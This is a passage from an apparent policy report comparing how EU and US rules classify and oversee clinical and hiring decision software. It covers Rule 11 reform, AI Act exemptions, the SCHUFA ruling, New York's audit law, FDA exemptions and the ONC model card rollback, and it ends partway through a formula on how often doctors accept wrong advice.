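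| Serious | Level III, class IIb | Level II, class IIa | Level I, class IIa |
| Non-serious | Level II, class IIa | Level I, class I | Level I, class I |

Alkhayat's own account fits this. She told the conference that putting a matrix into legal wording is "very complicated" and invited suggestions for improving the text.

If the draft is read as a grid, it puts software that informs or drives the care of non-serious conditions in class I. The current guidance puts those two cells in class IIa, and the other seven don't change. Software to predict migraines or manage cholesterol might benefit. Software for serious or critical conditions would still need a notified body, and that probably includes most decision support on hospital wards. Baker McKenzie is right about what the Commission wants, though the draft doesn't make it clear, as COCIR points out.

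An estimate of how many products would change class would help. The Council of the European Union records that the Commission thought an impact assessment unnecessary because the law's key features would stay the same.

The European Commission's proposal would also reduce the review of software that stays in its class. Notified bodies could audit a maker every 24 months instead of every 12 if earlier audits went well and nothing since has raised concern. They would make unannounced visits only when they have grounds for concern or an authority asks. In class IIa, they would no longer assess the part of the file on the device's design. A maker could also agree a plan for future changes with its notified body and then make those changes without telling it beforehand. The antibiotic program could therefore get less outside scrutiny than it does now even if it stayed in class IIa.

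### Writing "informs" instead of "drives"

COCIR also warns that makers could choose their own class. EU law classifies a device by its intended purpose, which the maker writes, and nothing stops a maker from describing software as "informing clinical management" rather than "driving" it. Two programs that do the same thing could then fall into different classes because their makers described them differently. An advice label has little effect on a device's class under the current Rule 11, but it would start to matter in Europe too.

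COCIR places this danger at the boundary of class I, which doesn't quite fit the draft. If class I is impossible, as COCIR argues, there is no such boundary to dispute. If the draft works as a grid, software that informs decisions falls in the same class as software that drives them for both serious and non-serious conditions. The two differ only in critical situations, where the choice is between IIa and IIb.

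A maker has more to gain at the other side of the grid, where software that diagnoses strokes would be in class III but would drop to class IIa if its maker said that it informs a doctor who makes the diagnosis. COCIR's point would apply more directly if Parliament or the Council corrected the draft by assigning software that informs to class I.

EU law limits how far a maker can rely on a modest label. It takes the intended purpose from the instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation as well as the label, so a brochure that promises faster diagnoses can undermine a label that claims less. A notified body can challenge the maker's description, but only for software in the classes it reviews. A maker that puts its own program in class I faces no such challenge before sale, and an authority would have to notice any problem later.

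### Professional oversight as an alternative

COCIR proposes replacing the terms "inform" and "drive" with a test of whether a health professional oversees the output. Software for non-serious conditions would be in class I with or without oversight. Software for serious or critical situations would be in class IIa with oversight. Without oversight, it would be in class IIb for serious situations and class III for critical ones.

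The idea comes partly from N81 and partly from the EU's AI Act, which has an exception for some systems that only assist a decision. It would also bring the American premise into European law, because a human check would lower the software's class. COCIR argues that software usually harms patients indirectly, through what someone does next, so professional review of the output makes harm less likely.

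COCIR argues that authorities can assess oversight in a way they can't assess "informing". They can ask whether a professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it, and whether that person can reject or override it. These are good questions, and they concern the hospital's workflow rather than how the manufacturer describes the software. COCIR says oversight must be "real and effective, not merely nominal or retrospective".

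COCIR's draft rule contains none of this. It refers to output "intended to be used" with or without professional oversight, but doesn't define oversight. The software's class would again depend on what the maker intends, and a maker can declare that a doctor will oversee the software as easily as it can write "informs". COCIR criticises the Commission for leaving key terms to later guidance, but its own draft does the same with "oversight", its most important term.

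COCIR's definition of oversight is also generous. A doctor who accepts or rejects every drug dose is "in the loop". A doctor who confirms nothing but monitors the software's performance over time, for example on a dashboard that shows whether its accuracy is slipping, is "on the loop", which also counts as oversight. The doctor may learn from the dashboard next month that the antibiotic program has been choosing badly, but that won't stop a wrong order tonight, so this kind of oversight seems retrospective.

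Even a doctor in the loop may click through, and COCIR's rule, like the US criteria, doesn't require the maker to measure *a*.

In COCIR's favour, a maker could never move software for serious or critical conditions below class IIa by declaring oversight, so a notified body would still see the file and could test the claim. But the maker would avoid the deeper review in class IIb or III and, in class III, the clinical investigation. COCIR thinks such investigations are often poorly suited to diagnostic software because studies of existing patient data can give stronger evidence. It would prefer no class III for independent software and offers a second version of its rule without that class.

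### The antibiotic program under three texts

The table assumes that pneumonia in a stable hospital patient is a serious situation and that pneumonia with sepsis is a critical one. The program counts as driving care when a doctor types or approves the order, and as treating the patient when it places the order alone. For both the current rule and the Commission's draft, the table gives the class from the grid, then the class on a literal reading if it differs.

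| Who decides, and for which patients | Current Rule 11 | Commission's draft | COCIR's main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders or approves, stable patients | IIa (literally IIb) | IIa (literally IIb) | IIa |
| Doctor orders or approves, patients with sepsis | IIb (literally III) | IIb (literally III) | IIa |
| Program orders alone, stable patients | IIb | IIb | IIb |
| Program orders alone, patients with sepsis | III | III | III |

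The Commission's reform does not change this program's class. Every version must be assessed by a notified body, including the one that only makes recommendations. In the US, that version could be exempt if it showed a ranked list to doctors who had time to review it.

The maker's wording can lower the program's class in two cases. If the program is described as one that "informs" doctors treating sepsis rather than driving their decisions, it drops from class IIb to IIa on the grid, under both the present guidance and the draft. Under COCIR's text, the program that orders drugs on its own drops from class III to IIa if a doctor watching a dashboard counts as overseeing it. This larger drop applies to the version in which nobody checks the drug before the order goes out.

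COCIR points out that the Commission's draft also doesn't make clear whether the "risk of causing" death comes from the software's output, the disease or the wider situation. If the disease counts, much hospital software belongs in the highest classes, because a disease such as pneumonia can kill whatever the software does. If only the output counts, the maker can argue that a pharmacist would catch most wrong drugs, and *a* again affects the classification without anyone having measured it.

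### The reform in December 2026

The current Rule 11 applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a new text and it takes effect. In Parliament, the public health committee (SANT) leads the work under the German member Oliver Schenk. Its draft report came out on 1 July 2026, according to *MedTech Monthly* (2026) from MedTech Europe, the industry's main European association. By early December the committee had approved its revisions, which largely keep the Commission's proposal, RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports. Earlier in the year, the Council of the European Union said Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027.

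The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position, called a general approach, on 8 December. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, responded the same day in *Medizinprodukte*, welcoming progress on the reform but warning that fewer independent checks and weaker AI safety requirements would leave gaps. It would prefer lighter and cheaper reviews for makers that have demonstrated high quality over lower requirements for everyone. Some TÜV companies are notified bodies and earn money from these reviews, so the association has as much at stake as COCIR does on the other side.

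In Great Britain, the rules still derive from the older EU directives, so much stand-alone software remains in class I and its makers certify it themselves. The government said in 2022 that it intended to classify software along the lines of the IMDRF's grid, which would move many programs into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows EU device law, so the Commission's proposal matters there directly. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes the proposal for the UK Parliament.

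## When a recommendation counts as a decision outside medicine

Europe's Rule 11 classifies medical software mainly by how badly a decision could harm the patient, and the test in US law is whether a clinician can check the advice. In hiring and lending law, the test is more often how much a score influences the decision that follows. The tests for influence differ, so the same score can count as advice under one law and as the decision under another.

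Suppose a program reads job applications and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Its maker labels the score "for information only" and states that a recruiter decides. A supermarket chain interviews the twenty highest scorers and rejects everyone else without reading their applications. An architecture firm uses the same program, but a partner reads and grades every application before seeing the score, and the partner's grade counts for more.

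### The AI Act's exception for minor influence

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats certain uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education and policing, as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Makers of hiring software check their own compliance, without a notified body, so a high-risk hiring program gets less outside review than a class IIa medical device.

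Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. The maker has to show that the system is meant to do at least one of four things:

1. perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate documents
2. improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text
3. detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent marking, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it
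4. prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these conditions narrowly. The guidelines won't bind courts, and the privacy software company Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026.

According to the Commission, a maker can't escape the high-risk category "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement. High-risk systems must already have human oversight, so it would be odd if promising oversight removed the classification. A person's role matters only as evidence that the software's task is procedural, preparatory or a refinement of finished work.

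The Commission also distinguishes general information from advice on a case. Software that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions may count as preparatory, but software that recommends an outcome for a particular claimant does not, because the Commission considers that it plays "a decisive role". This approach is nearly the reverse of the US exemption for clinical software, which exists for recommendations about individual patients.

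In one of its examples, the Commission classes a ranking of the "top 5 candidates" as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. The Commission doesn't ask for evidence that anyone follows the recommendation, so a maker gains nothing under this test by showing that recruiters often reject bad scores. This approach is cautious, and it spares authorities from studying every customer's hiring process.

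The four conditions don't matter for the hiring score anyway, because a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things such as people's performance at work, reliability or health. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. The tool could meet the third condition, but it loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Scoring job applicants is a much clearer case of profiling.

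The exception doesn't cover the antibiotic program either. If the program uses AI, it is high-risk under a separate provision, Article 6(1), because it is a medical device that a notified body has to assess.

### Makers who exempt themselves

The maker decides whether Article 6(3) applies. It must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the document, reclassify the system and fine a maker that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

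As with medical devices, the maker's sales materials help determine the intended purpose. According to the European Commission, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service fails if the marketing promotes them. Splitting a product into harmless-looking modules doesn't avoid the rules either, because the Commission assesses the modules together if their joint output materially influences a decision.

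The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, did not change the exception. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds three paragraphs to Article 6, but they concern safety components and products that need outside assessment. Makers that exempt themselves must still register but will have to supply less information. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

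The more important change for hiring software is the delay. Leaseurope (2026), the European leasing industry's association, explains that the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

### When a credit score was the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision about a person, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship, 2023). The law allows such decisions only in limited circumstances, for example with the person's explicit consent, and then generally requires safeguards such as a chance to have a human intervene.

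Companies can try to avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate a score and another make the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the result to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known in court as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA for information about the score. If only the lender made a decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA.

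The Court of Justice rejected that view in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The Court had two main reasons. The first was that a low score leads lenders to refuse "in almost all cases", according to the passage quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. The second was that treating the score as preparation for the lender's decision would leave a gap in the law. As the law firm TLT points out, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the bank wouldn't have that information to give.

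The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the article protects people who have never heard of it and never object.

"In almost all cases" describes how often lenders follow low scores, right or wrong. This rate differs from *a*, the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, but it can set a minimum for *a*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and that 10 of the 100 scores are wrong. Even if both of the scores it overruled were wrong, the bank followed the other eight wrong scores, so *a* is at least 80 per cent. If only one score in 100 were wrong, it could be one of the two the bank overruled, so the same refusal rate would not set a minimum above zero.

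The Court took lenders' strong reliance on the score from the German court's description, as Verfassungsblog notes, rather than measuring it, and it set no threshold. A lender that refuses nearly all low scorers is an easy case, but one that refuses 70 per cent of them would be much harder to classify. The agency's legal position also depends on its customers, because the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does.

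### New York's test of weight

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use such tools, rather than the tools' makers, to get an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

The city's consumer and worker protection department defined the phrase more narrowly than it sounds. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, a tool is covered only if the employer does one of three things:

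- relies on its output alone
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a person's judgement

Strangely, this means the law can apply to a score that carries less weight and not to one that carries more. It applies if an employer gives a score 30 per cent of the weight and no other criterion more than 25 per cent, but not if another employer gives the same score 40 per cent and an interview 45 per cent.

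The audit is narrower than the evidence a device maker has to gather. It compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. It doesn't test whether the tool picks good workers or whether recruiters notice its mistakes, and the law sets no maximum disparity.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents, searching as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

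These figures suggest, but can't prove, that employers widely ignored the law. A silent employer might be acting legally because it uses no such tool, or because it has decided that it gives another criterion more weight than the tool's output. It might also be unaware of the law or be hiding an audit with bad results. Some employers may have emailed notices to applicants or posted audits where the students didn't find them.

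The difficulty is that the study observes one number, which is the product of two unknown ones:

share of employers publishing = share covered by the law × share of covered employers that publish

About 4.6 per cent of these employers published an audit. If the law covered 5 per cent of the employers, 92 per cent of those covered published one. If it covered half, only about 9 per cent did. Applicants can't tell these situations apart because employers don't have to report that they have exempted themselves. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like this, where the public cannot tell whether a missing document means a breach.

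Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. A ratio of 1 would mean a tool treated two groups equally. US employers commonly use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, and a lower ratio can prompt a discrimination inquiry. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the good results. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason not to publish it or to change how much weight the tool gets, so the published audits probably aren't a fair sample.

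Gerchick et al. (2025) later collected every public audit report they knew of and had found 44 by early November 2024.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement over the period July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the city department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. The auditors also placed test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply.

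The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. These could show how an employer actually uses a score, even when the employer has published no audit to review.

The EU's registration rule partly solves this problem, because makers that use the Article 6(3) exception have to leave a public record of it. But a maker that decides its product isn't on the AI Act's list at all doesn't have to register, so outsiders would again have no record of the decision.

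### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The pressure for the change included an executive order from President Trump and an AI developer's lawsuit, which the US Justice Department supported (Holland & Knight, 2026).

The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as decisions about jobs and education. The National Law Review (2026) paraphrases this as playing a meaningful role. On that reading, the test is broader than New York's, because a tool can be covered without being the most important factor.

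The new duties are lighter, however. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that Colorado dropped risk assessment programmes, impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. Companies will instead have to notify people and make disclosures after an unfavourable outcome. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). People may learn more about the tools that affect them, but the state will require less evidence that those tools work safely.

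California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions describe human review better than the word "oversight" alone, although a reviewer could meet all three and still miss most wrong scores.

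### The hiring score under each test

The table assumes that each law applies to both employers. The GDPR row extends the SCHUFA judgment from credit to hiring. The judgment's reasoning supports this extension, but the Court hasn't ruled on it.

| Test | Supermarket chain | Architecture firm | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | High-risk | High-risk | Intended purpose and profiling |
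| GDPR, Article 22 | Automated decision | Probably not | How strongly the employer relies on the score |
| New York City | Covered | Not covered, unless the score overrules the partner | Weight the employer gives the score |
| Colorado | Covered | Possibly covered | Whether the score materially influences the decision |
| California | Covered | Not covered if the partner's review is real | What the partner knows, reads and can change |

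The maker's description of what the program does matters most under the AI Act. A "for information only" label doesn't help, because the maker still sells the program to evaluate applicants. If the program only converted applications into a standard format, without scoring anyone, the maker could probably claim the exception.

The other tests depend on how the employer uses the score, so the label doesn't help the supermarket. Use can also change without anyone outside the employer noticing. After a few busy months, the partner at the architecture firm might start looking at the scores first and reading only the top-scoring applications. The firm would then probably need an annual audit in New York, although neither the software nor the label had changed. Records of how often the partner departed from the score could reveal the shift, but keeping them isn't one of the law's main duties, which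 are to audit, publish and notify.

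## Which checks exempt medical software escapes, and what they are worth

New York's hiring law doesn't require employers to record how often people overrule a score. US medical device law requires much more record-keeping and covers a product from before its sale until the last customer stops using it. None of these duties apply to software outside the legal definition of a device.

| Duty of a device maker | What it adds | Without device status |
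|---|---|---|
| Premarket review, where the type of device requires it | FDA staff examine the maker's evidence before sale | The maker judges its own evidence |
| Quality system | Written procedures for design, testing, complaints and corrections, open to FDA inspectors | Whatever procedures the maker or its customers choose |
| Registration and listing | The FDA knows that the maker and the product exist | The FDA may never hear of the product |
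| Reports of adverse events | The maker must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Reports are voluntary |
| Recalls | Corrections that reduce a risk to health go on a public record | The maker can fix a dangerous fault in an update and tell nobody |

Hospitals also have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but this duty doesn't cover exempt software. The remaining checks are mostly private: the hospital's own testing, its contract with the maker and the threat of a lawsuit.

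Software under enforcement discretion, such as the antibiotic program that names a single drug, is still a device, so every duty in the table legally applies to it. But the FDA says it does not intend to enforce "requirements under the FD&C Act" for such software, which includes reports and quality systems as well as premarket review. A patient is therefore no better protected than with software outside the definition, unless the maker chooses to comply anyway. The maker has some reason to do so, because the FDA could end the policy and then ask for design and complaint records, which nobody can write truthfully after the fact.

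### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, an electronic health records company, supplied hospitals with a model that estimated which inpatients were developing sepsis. Hospitals used it without any FDA review. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an external validation, a test of the model on patients whose data had not been used to develop it.

The case became a standard warning about trusting a maker's own figures. In *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, one contributor concludes from it that a vendor's positive reports don't guarantee good performance in a hospital's own patients, and calls local validation "nonnegotiable".

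A maker can report its figures honestly and still mislead a hospital. In an invented example, a model flags 80 per cent of patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who don't (its false-alarm rate). In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, it raises 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so nearly half are right. In a hospital where only 20 of every 1,000 have it, the model raises 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones. Staff there have to check about seven flagged patients to find one with sepsis, although the model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same in both hospitals.

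Sensitivity can also overstate how useful a model is. If a doctor has already recognised sepsis and started antibiotics, an alert an hour later still counts as a correct detection but doesn't help the patient. A useful validation has to compare the time of the alert with the time of treatment.

If the software had been regulated as a device, premarket review would probably have helped, because the maker would have had to show its evidence to someone with no stake in the sale. But the FDA would have seen results from a limited set of hospitals, and other hospitals could not have learned from the clearance how many false alerts to expect. The duty to report injuries would have helped less, because when a model misses a case, nothing appears on the screen and staff have no obvious reason to blame the model.

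The rules have changed since 2021. The FDA now treats sepsis alarms as devices. Since January 2025, makers of certified health records have also had to disclose how predictive tools such as sepsis alerts work, though that requirement is about to end.

Some critics think stricter treatment also does harm. *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, says that developers remove time-sensitive alerts and avoid giving specific probabilities so that their products won't count as devices, which leaves clinicians with weaker tools than the technology allows. Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026) adds that some manufacturers have dropped promising tools, citing the cost and complexity of FDA authorisation, while others design products to avoid FDA regulation.

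If this is right, device status can harm patients by depriving them of good alerts. The Epic case illustrates that bad alerts can harm them too. Which harm is larger depends on how many of the missing alerts would have worked, and the makers who removed them had little reason to find out.

### Why a lack of reports proves little

A fault enters the statistics only after several things have happened. Someone has to notice that a patient came to harm, trace the harm to the software, and report it to somebody who keeps count:

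expected reports = harmful mistakes × share noticed × share traced to the software × share reported

Suppose the antibiotic program harms 100 patients in a year. Doctors notice that something went wrong in a fifth of these cases, since patients with pneumonia often get worse anyway. They trace a fifth of the cases they notice to the program, and report a tenth of the cases they trace. The expected number of reports that year is 0.4. If reports arrive independently, there is a 67 per cent chance that the maker receives none.

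A much safer program, which harms only 10 patients, would have a 96 per cent chance of producing no reports. Someone who initially thought the two programs equally likely should, after a year without reports, put the chance of having the safer one at only 59 per cent. If 1 harmful mistake in 20 led to a report, a year without reports would raise that chance to 99 per cent, so a lack of reports is good evidence of safety only where enough harmful mistakes are reported.

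Device status improves these odds less than the table above suggests, because it obliges a maker to pass on what it learns but can't make a doctor notice a mistake. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, warn that voluntary reporting by clinicians leads to missing reports and late warnings even for approved products. They also describe how evidence of a mistake can disappear when an AI tool that writes up consultations invents a detail and nobody corrects it. Later notes may repeat the detail, and readers can no longer tell where it came from.

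Mistakes are easier to count when someone records every output and what people did with it. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a blog about health care and AI, reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and that the share approved rose to 84 per cent after clinicians' review. If the clinicians overturned none of the AI's approvals, they approved 58 per cent of the requests that it had not approved (22 of every 38).

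Some of those reversals may reflect documents that arrived later rather than mistakes by the AI. Still, outsiders can debate the figure because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to get them. The records also show that Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors in the first three months without announcing it. A hospital that buys exempt software and keeps no such log can't produce a comparable figure, and neither can the maker.

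### Is FDA review worth much?

The opposite view is that exempt software escapes very little scrutiny, because the FDA's review of AI devices is thin. The evidence for this is fairly strong.

By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices, 295 of them that year, according to *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) in The Regulatory Review. Randomised trials supported fewer than 2 per cent of the total. The essay, by Michael Craige, who runs a company called Precoh, also cites a 2025 analysis of the public summaries that accompany most clearances. Most of the summaries lacked details of the study's design, the number of patients or who the patients were.

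Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The Bipartisan Policy Center notes that this often requires no clinical trial. Ong and colleagues report that close to two-thirds of AI software devices were cleared this way. They also describe a problem called predicate creep, in which each new device differs a little from its predicate and then becomes the predicate for another. After several rounds, a product may have little in common with the one that regulators examined closely. Some AI models have had predicates that didn't use machine learning.

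These findings justify doubts about what clearance proves, but they don't show that review is worthless. A randomised trial is the best way to learn whether a tool improves patients' health, but it is often unnecessary for checking whether software measures a tumour correctly. Public summaries can be thin, but FDA reviewers can ask for details that are never published, so the 2025 analysis is better evidence about what hospitals can find out than about what the FDA knew.

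Critics of the FDA point out that fewer than 2 per cent of authorised devices have randomised trials behind them. Researchers can calculate that figure only because the FDA publishes a list of the products it authorises as devices. No such list exists for exempt software, so nobody can calculate the equivalent percentage.

Recalls are easy to misread for the same reason. A recall of a cleared device is evidence against the review, which missed a fault, but also evidence for monitoring after sale, because someone found the fault and the correction became public. If the antibiotic program were exempt and its maker discovered that it ignored kidney results, the maker could correct the code overnight without a recall, and the hospital might never learn which patients had received the wrong dose.

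A recall rate therefore can't show whether devices are safer than exempt software. A fair test would compare the mistakes made by similar regulated and exempt programs in the same hospitals.

Some experts think the FDA should do more because the current system is weak. According to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025), a report in the medical journal JAMA in October 2025 recommended wider FDA oversight and better tools for measuring whether AI works in clinical settings. The two recommendations belong together, because extending a review that requires little evidence to more products would mostly add paperwork.

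### The rise and fall of the model card

For almost two years, another federal rule covered part of the gap. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes, and Craige reports that more than 96 per cent of US hospitals use certified systems.

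In December 2023, ONC finalised a rule that made developers of certified systems tell users about their predictive tools. Healthcare Dive reported that the information would cover how to use a tool, its known risks and inappropriate uses, and how the developer maintains it. The list had 31 items, including who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performed in validation. People called the result a model card and compared it to a nutrition label. The rule also required developers to identify and reduce the risks of each tool.

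The rule applied whether or not a tool was a medical device, so it covered some of the software that the Cures Act had removed from the FDA's authority. If the exempt antibiotic program came as part of a certified health record, the hospital could see how the maker had tested it, even though the FDA had never asked the maker for that information.

On 22 December 2025, ONC proposed removing the requirement (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2025), and it finalised the change in October 2026. The rule, HTI-5, cuts 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven. Developers will no longer have to display the information, keep it up to date or undergo certification audits of how they watch for declining performance (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). Nonalgorithmic gives the effective date as 28 December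 2026. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the proposal kept a basic requirement for certified systems to offer decision support.

According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC gave three reasons: that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

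The first reason is probably true, since a doctor on a night shift has no time to read about training data, but it is somewhat beside the point. A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed the removal. Some argued, as Craige does, that the main readers were the hospital committees that buy software and check on it later. Knowing how often those committees used the cards would settle much of this dispute.

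ONC expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year for ever, discounted at 7 per cent. This total covers all the changes in the rule. Dropping model cards alone must save less, but the total doesn't show how much.

The third reason is the weakest, because ONC leaves the safety of algorithms to the FDA, but Congress has told the FDA not to regulate many of them. Nonalgorithmic points out that the discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for exempt tools. A program that recommends the wrong antibiotic equally often for every group of patients could comply with that rule.

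The loss is limited, though, because a model card contains the maker's account of its own tests. The hospitals in the sepsis example could have read an accurate card and still been surprised by the number of false alerts. The card's main use was to let a hospital hold the maker to its reported results when the hospital's own turned out worse.

Craige would have kept the disclosures and made developers publish them in machine-readable form, with a new version for every update, so that hospitals and insurers could check them continuously. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital system may get it, but a small one has less bargaining power. Each hospital system will also have to write its own list of questions.

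Fewer rules may not speed up adoption as much as ONC hopes. The US health department asked the public how to encourage clinical AI. According to JD Supra's *HHS Asks the Public*, several respondents said that unclear expectations about accountability, liability and monitoring can slow or block the use of tools not regulated as medical devices.

### What a hospital can check for itself

With fewer federal checks, more of the checking falls to hospitals. The Penn LDI contributor recommends that each health system have a process for reporting harm and a body that governs how it acquires, validates, monitors and retires AI tools. Nonalgorithmic adds that hospitals should record which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. If someone later judged which of the antibiotic program's recommendations had been wrong, such a log would let hospitals estimate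 *a*, the share of wrong recommendations that doctors follow.

Small hospitals have too few cases to measure precisely how well a model works. If a sepsis model catches 80 per cent of cases in a local test that includes 1,000 patients with sepsis, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way. With 50 such patients it is about 11 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 91 per cent.

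Checks for bias are harder still, because they divide the patients into groups. If 10 of the 50 belong to an ethnic minority, the margin of error for that group is roughly 25 points, so a hospital could run the test carefully and still miss a serious disparity. Hospitals could pool their results, but only if they used the same version of the software and defined sepsis in the same way.

Several US states are setting up sandboxes, supervised settings in which companies can test health care AI. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work (interview in Hughes 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). A sandbox could supply some of that proof and save each hospital from starting from scratch. But if taking part is voluntary, the makers of the most doubtful products are the least likely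 to volunteer.

Independent researchers could also help, but Goodman and Morgan warn that if companies don't share their data, careful review may not happen until patients have been harmed.

### Gottlieb's proposal for academic medical centres

Large teaching hospitals often have researchers who can build a model, many patients to test it on and doctors who can tell the researchers when it goes wrong, which other hospitals lack. In a 2026 article in JAMA Health Forum, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed that Congress create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres such as these develop and use. The models would be regulated, but not as commercial medical devices. Three experts supported the plan in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

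Gottlieb had earlier criticised the FDA for regulating too much. AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* argues that treating analytically advanced tools as devices could keep them out of electronic health records, where they would be most useful. The newer proposal is consistent with that worry, but under it some oversight would still have to replace device regulation.

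The idea makes most sense for software used where it was developed. If a teaching hospital writes its own antibiotic program, its staff know which bacteria are resistant locally, can compare every recommendation with what happened to the patient, and can switch the program off within hours. A commercial maker with customers in 40 states would find all of this harder.

But the hospital would also be judging its own product. The researchers who built the program may hope to publish a success, and their colleagues may hesitate to report its failures. A separate framework would need someone outside the hospital to review the results, or it would have the same main weakness as exempt software.

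It would also need a rule for sharing the program with other hospitals. A smaller hospital nearby might ask for a copy, and its patients may be older and its bacteria resistant to different drugs. The developers' local knowledge would not protect those patients, and the smaller hospital would be in much the same position as a customer relying on a vendor's figures.

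## How often people catch wrong advice

A hospital that relies on a vendor's figures also relies on its own doctors to notice when the software is wrong. How much protection they give depends on *a*, the acceptance rate of wrong advice:

wrong actions = error rate × *a*

Suppose, for illustration, that the antibiotic program picks a wrong drug for 5 per cent of patients and doctors follow 70 per cent of its wrong picks. Then 3.5 per cent of patients get a wrong drug. If the maker halves the program's error rate, this falls to 1.75 per cent. To achieve the same through review alone, *a* would have to fall to 35 per cent, so doctors would have to more than double the share of mistakes they catch, from 30 to 65 per cent.

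The formula leaves out the good advice that doctors reject. Let *r* be the share of right recommendations that they replace with something wrong:

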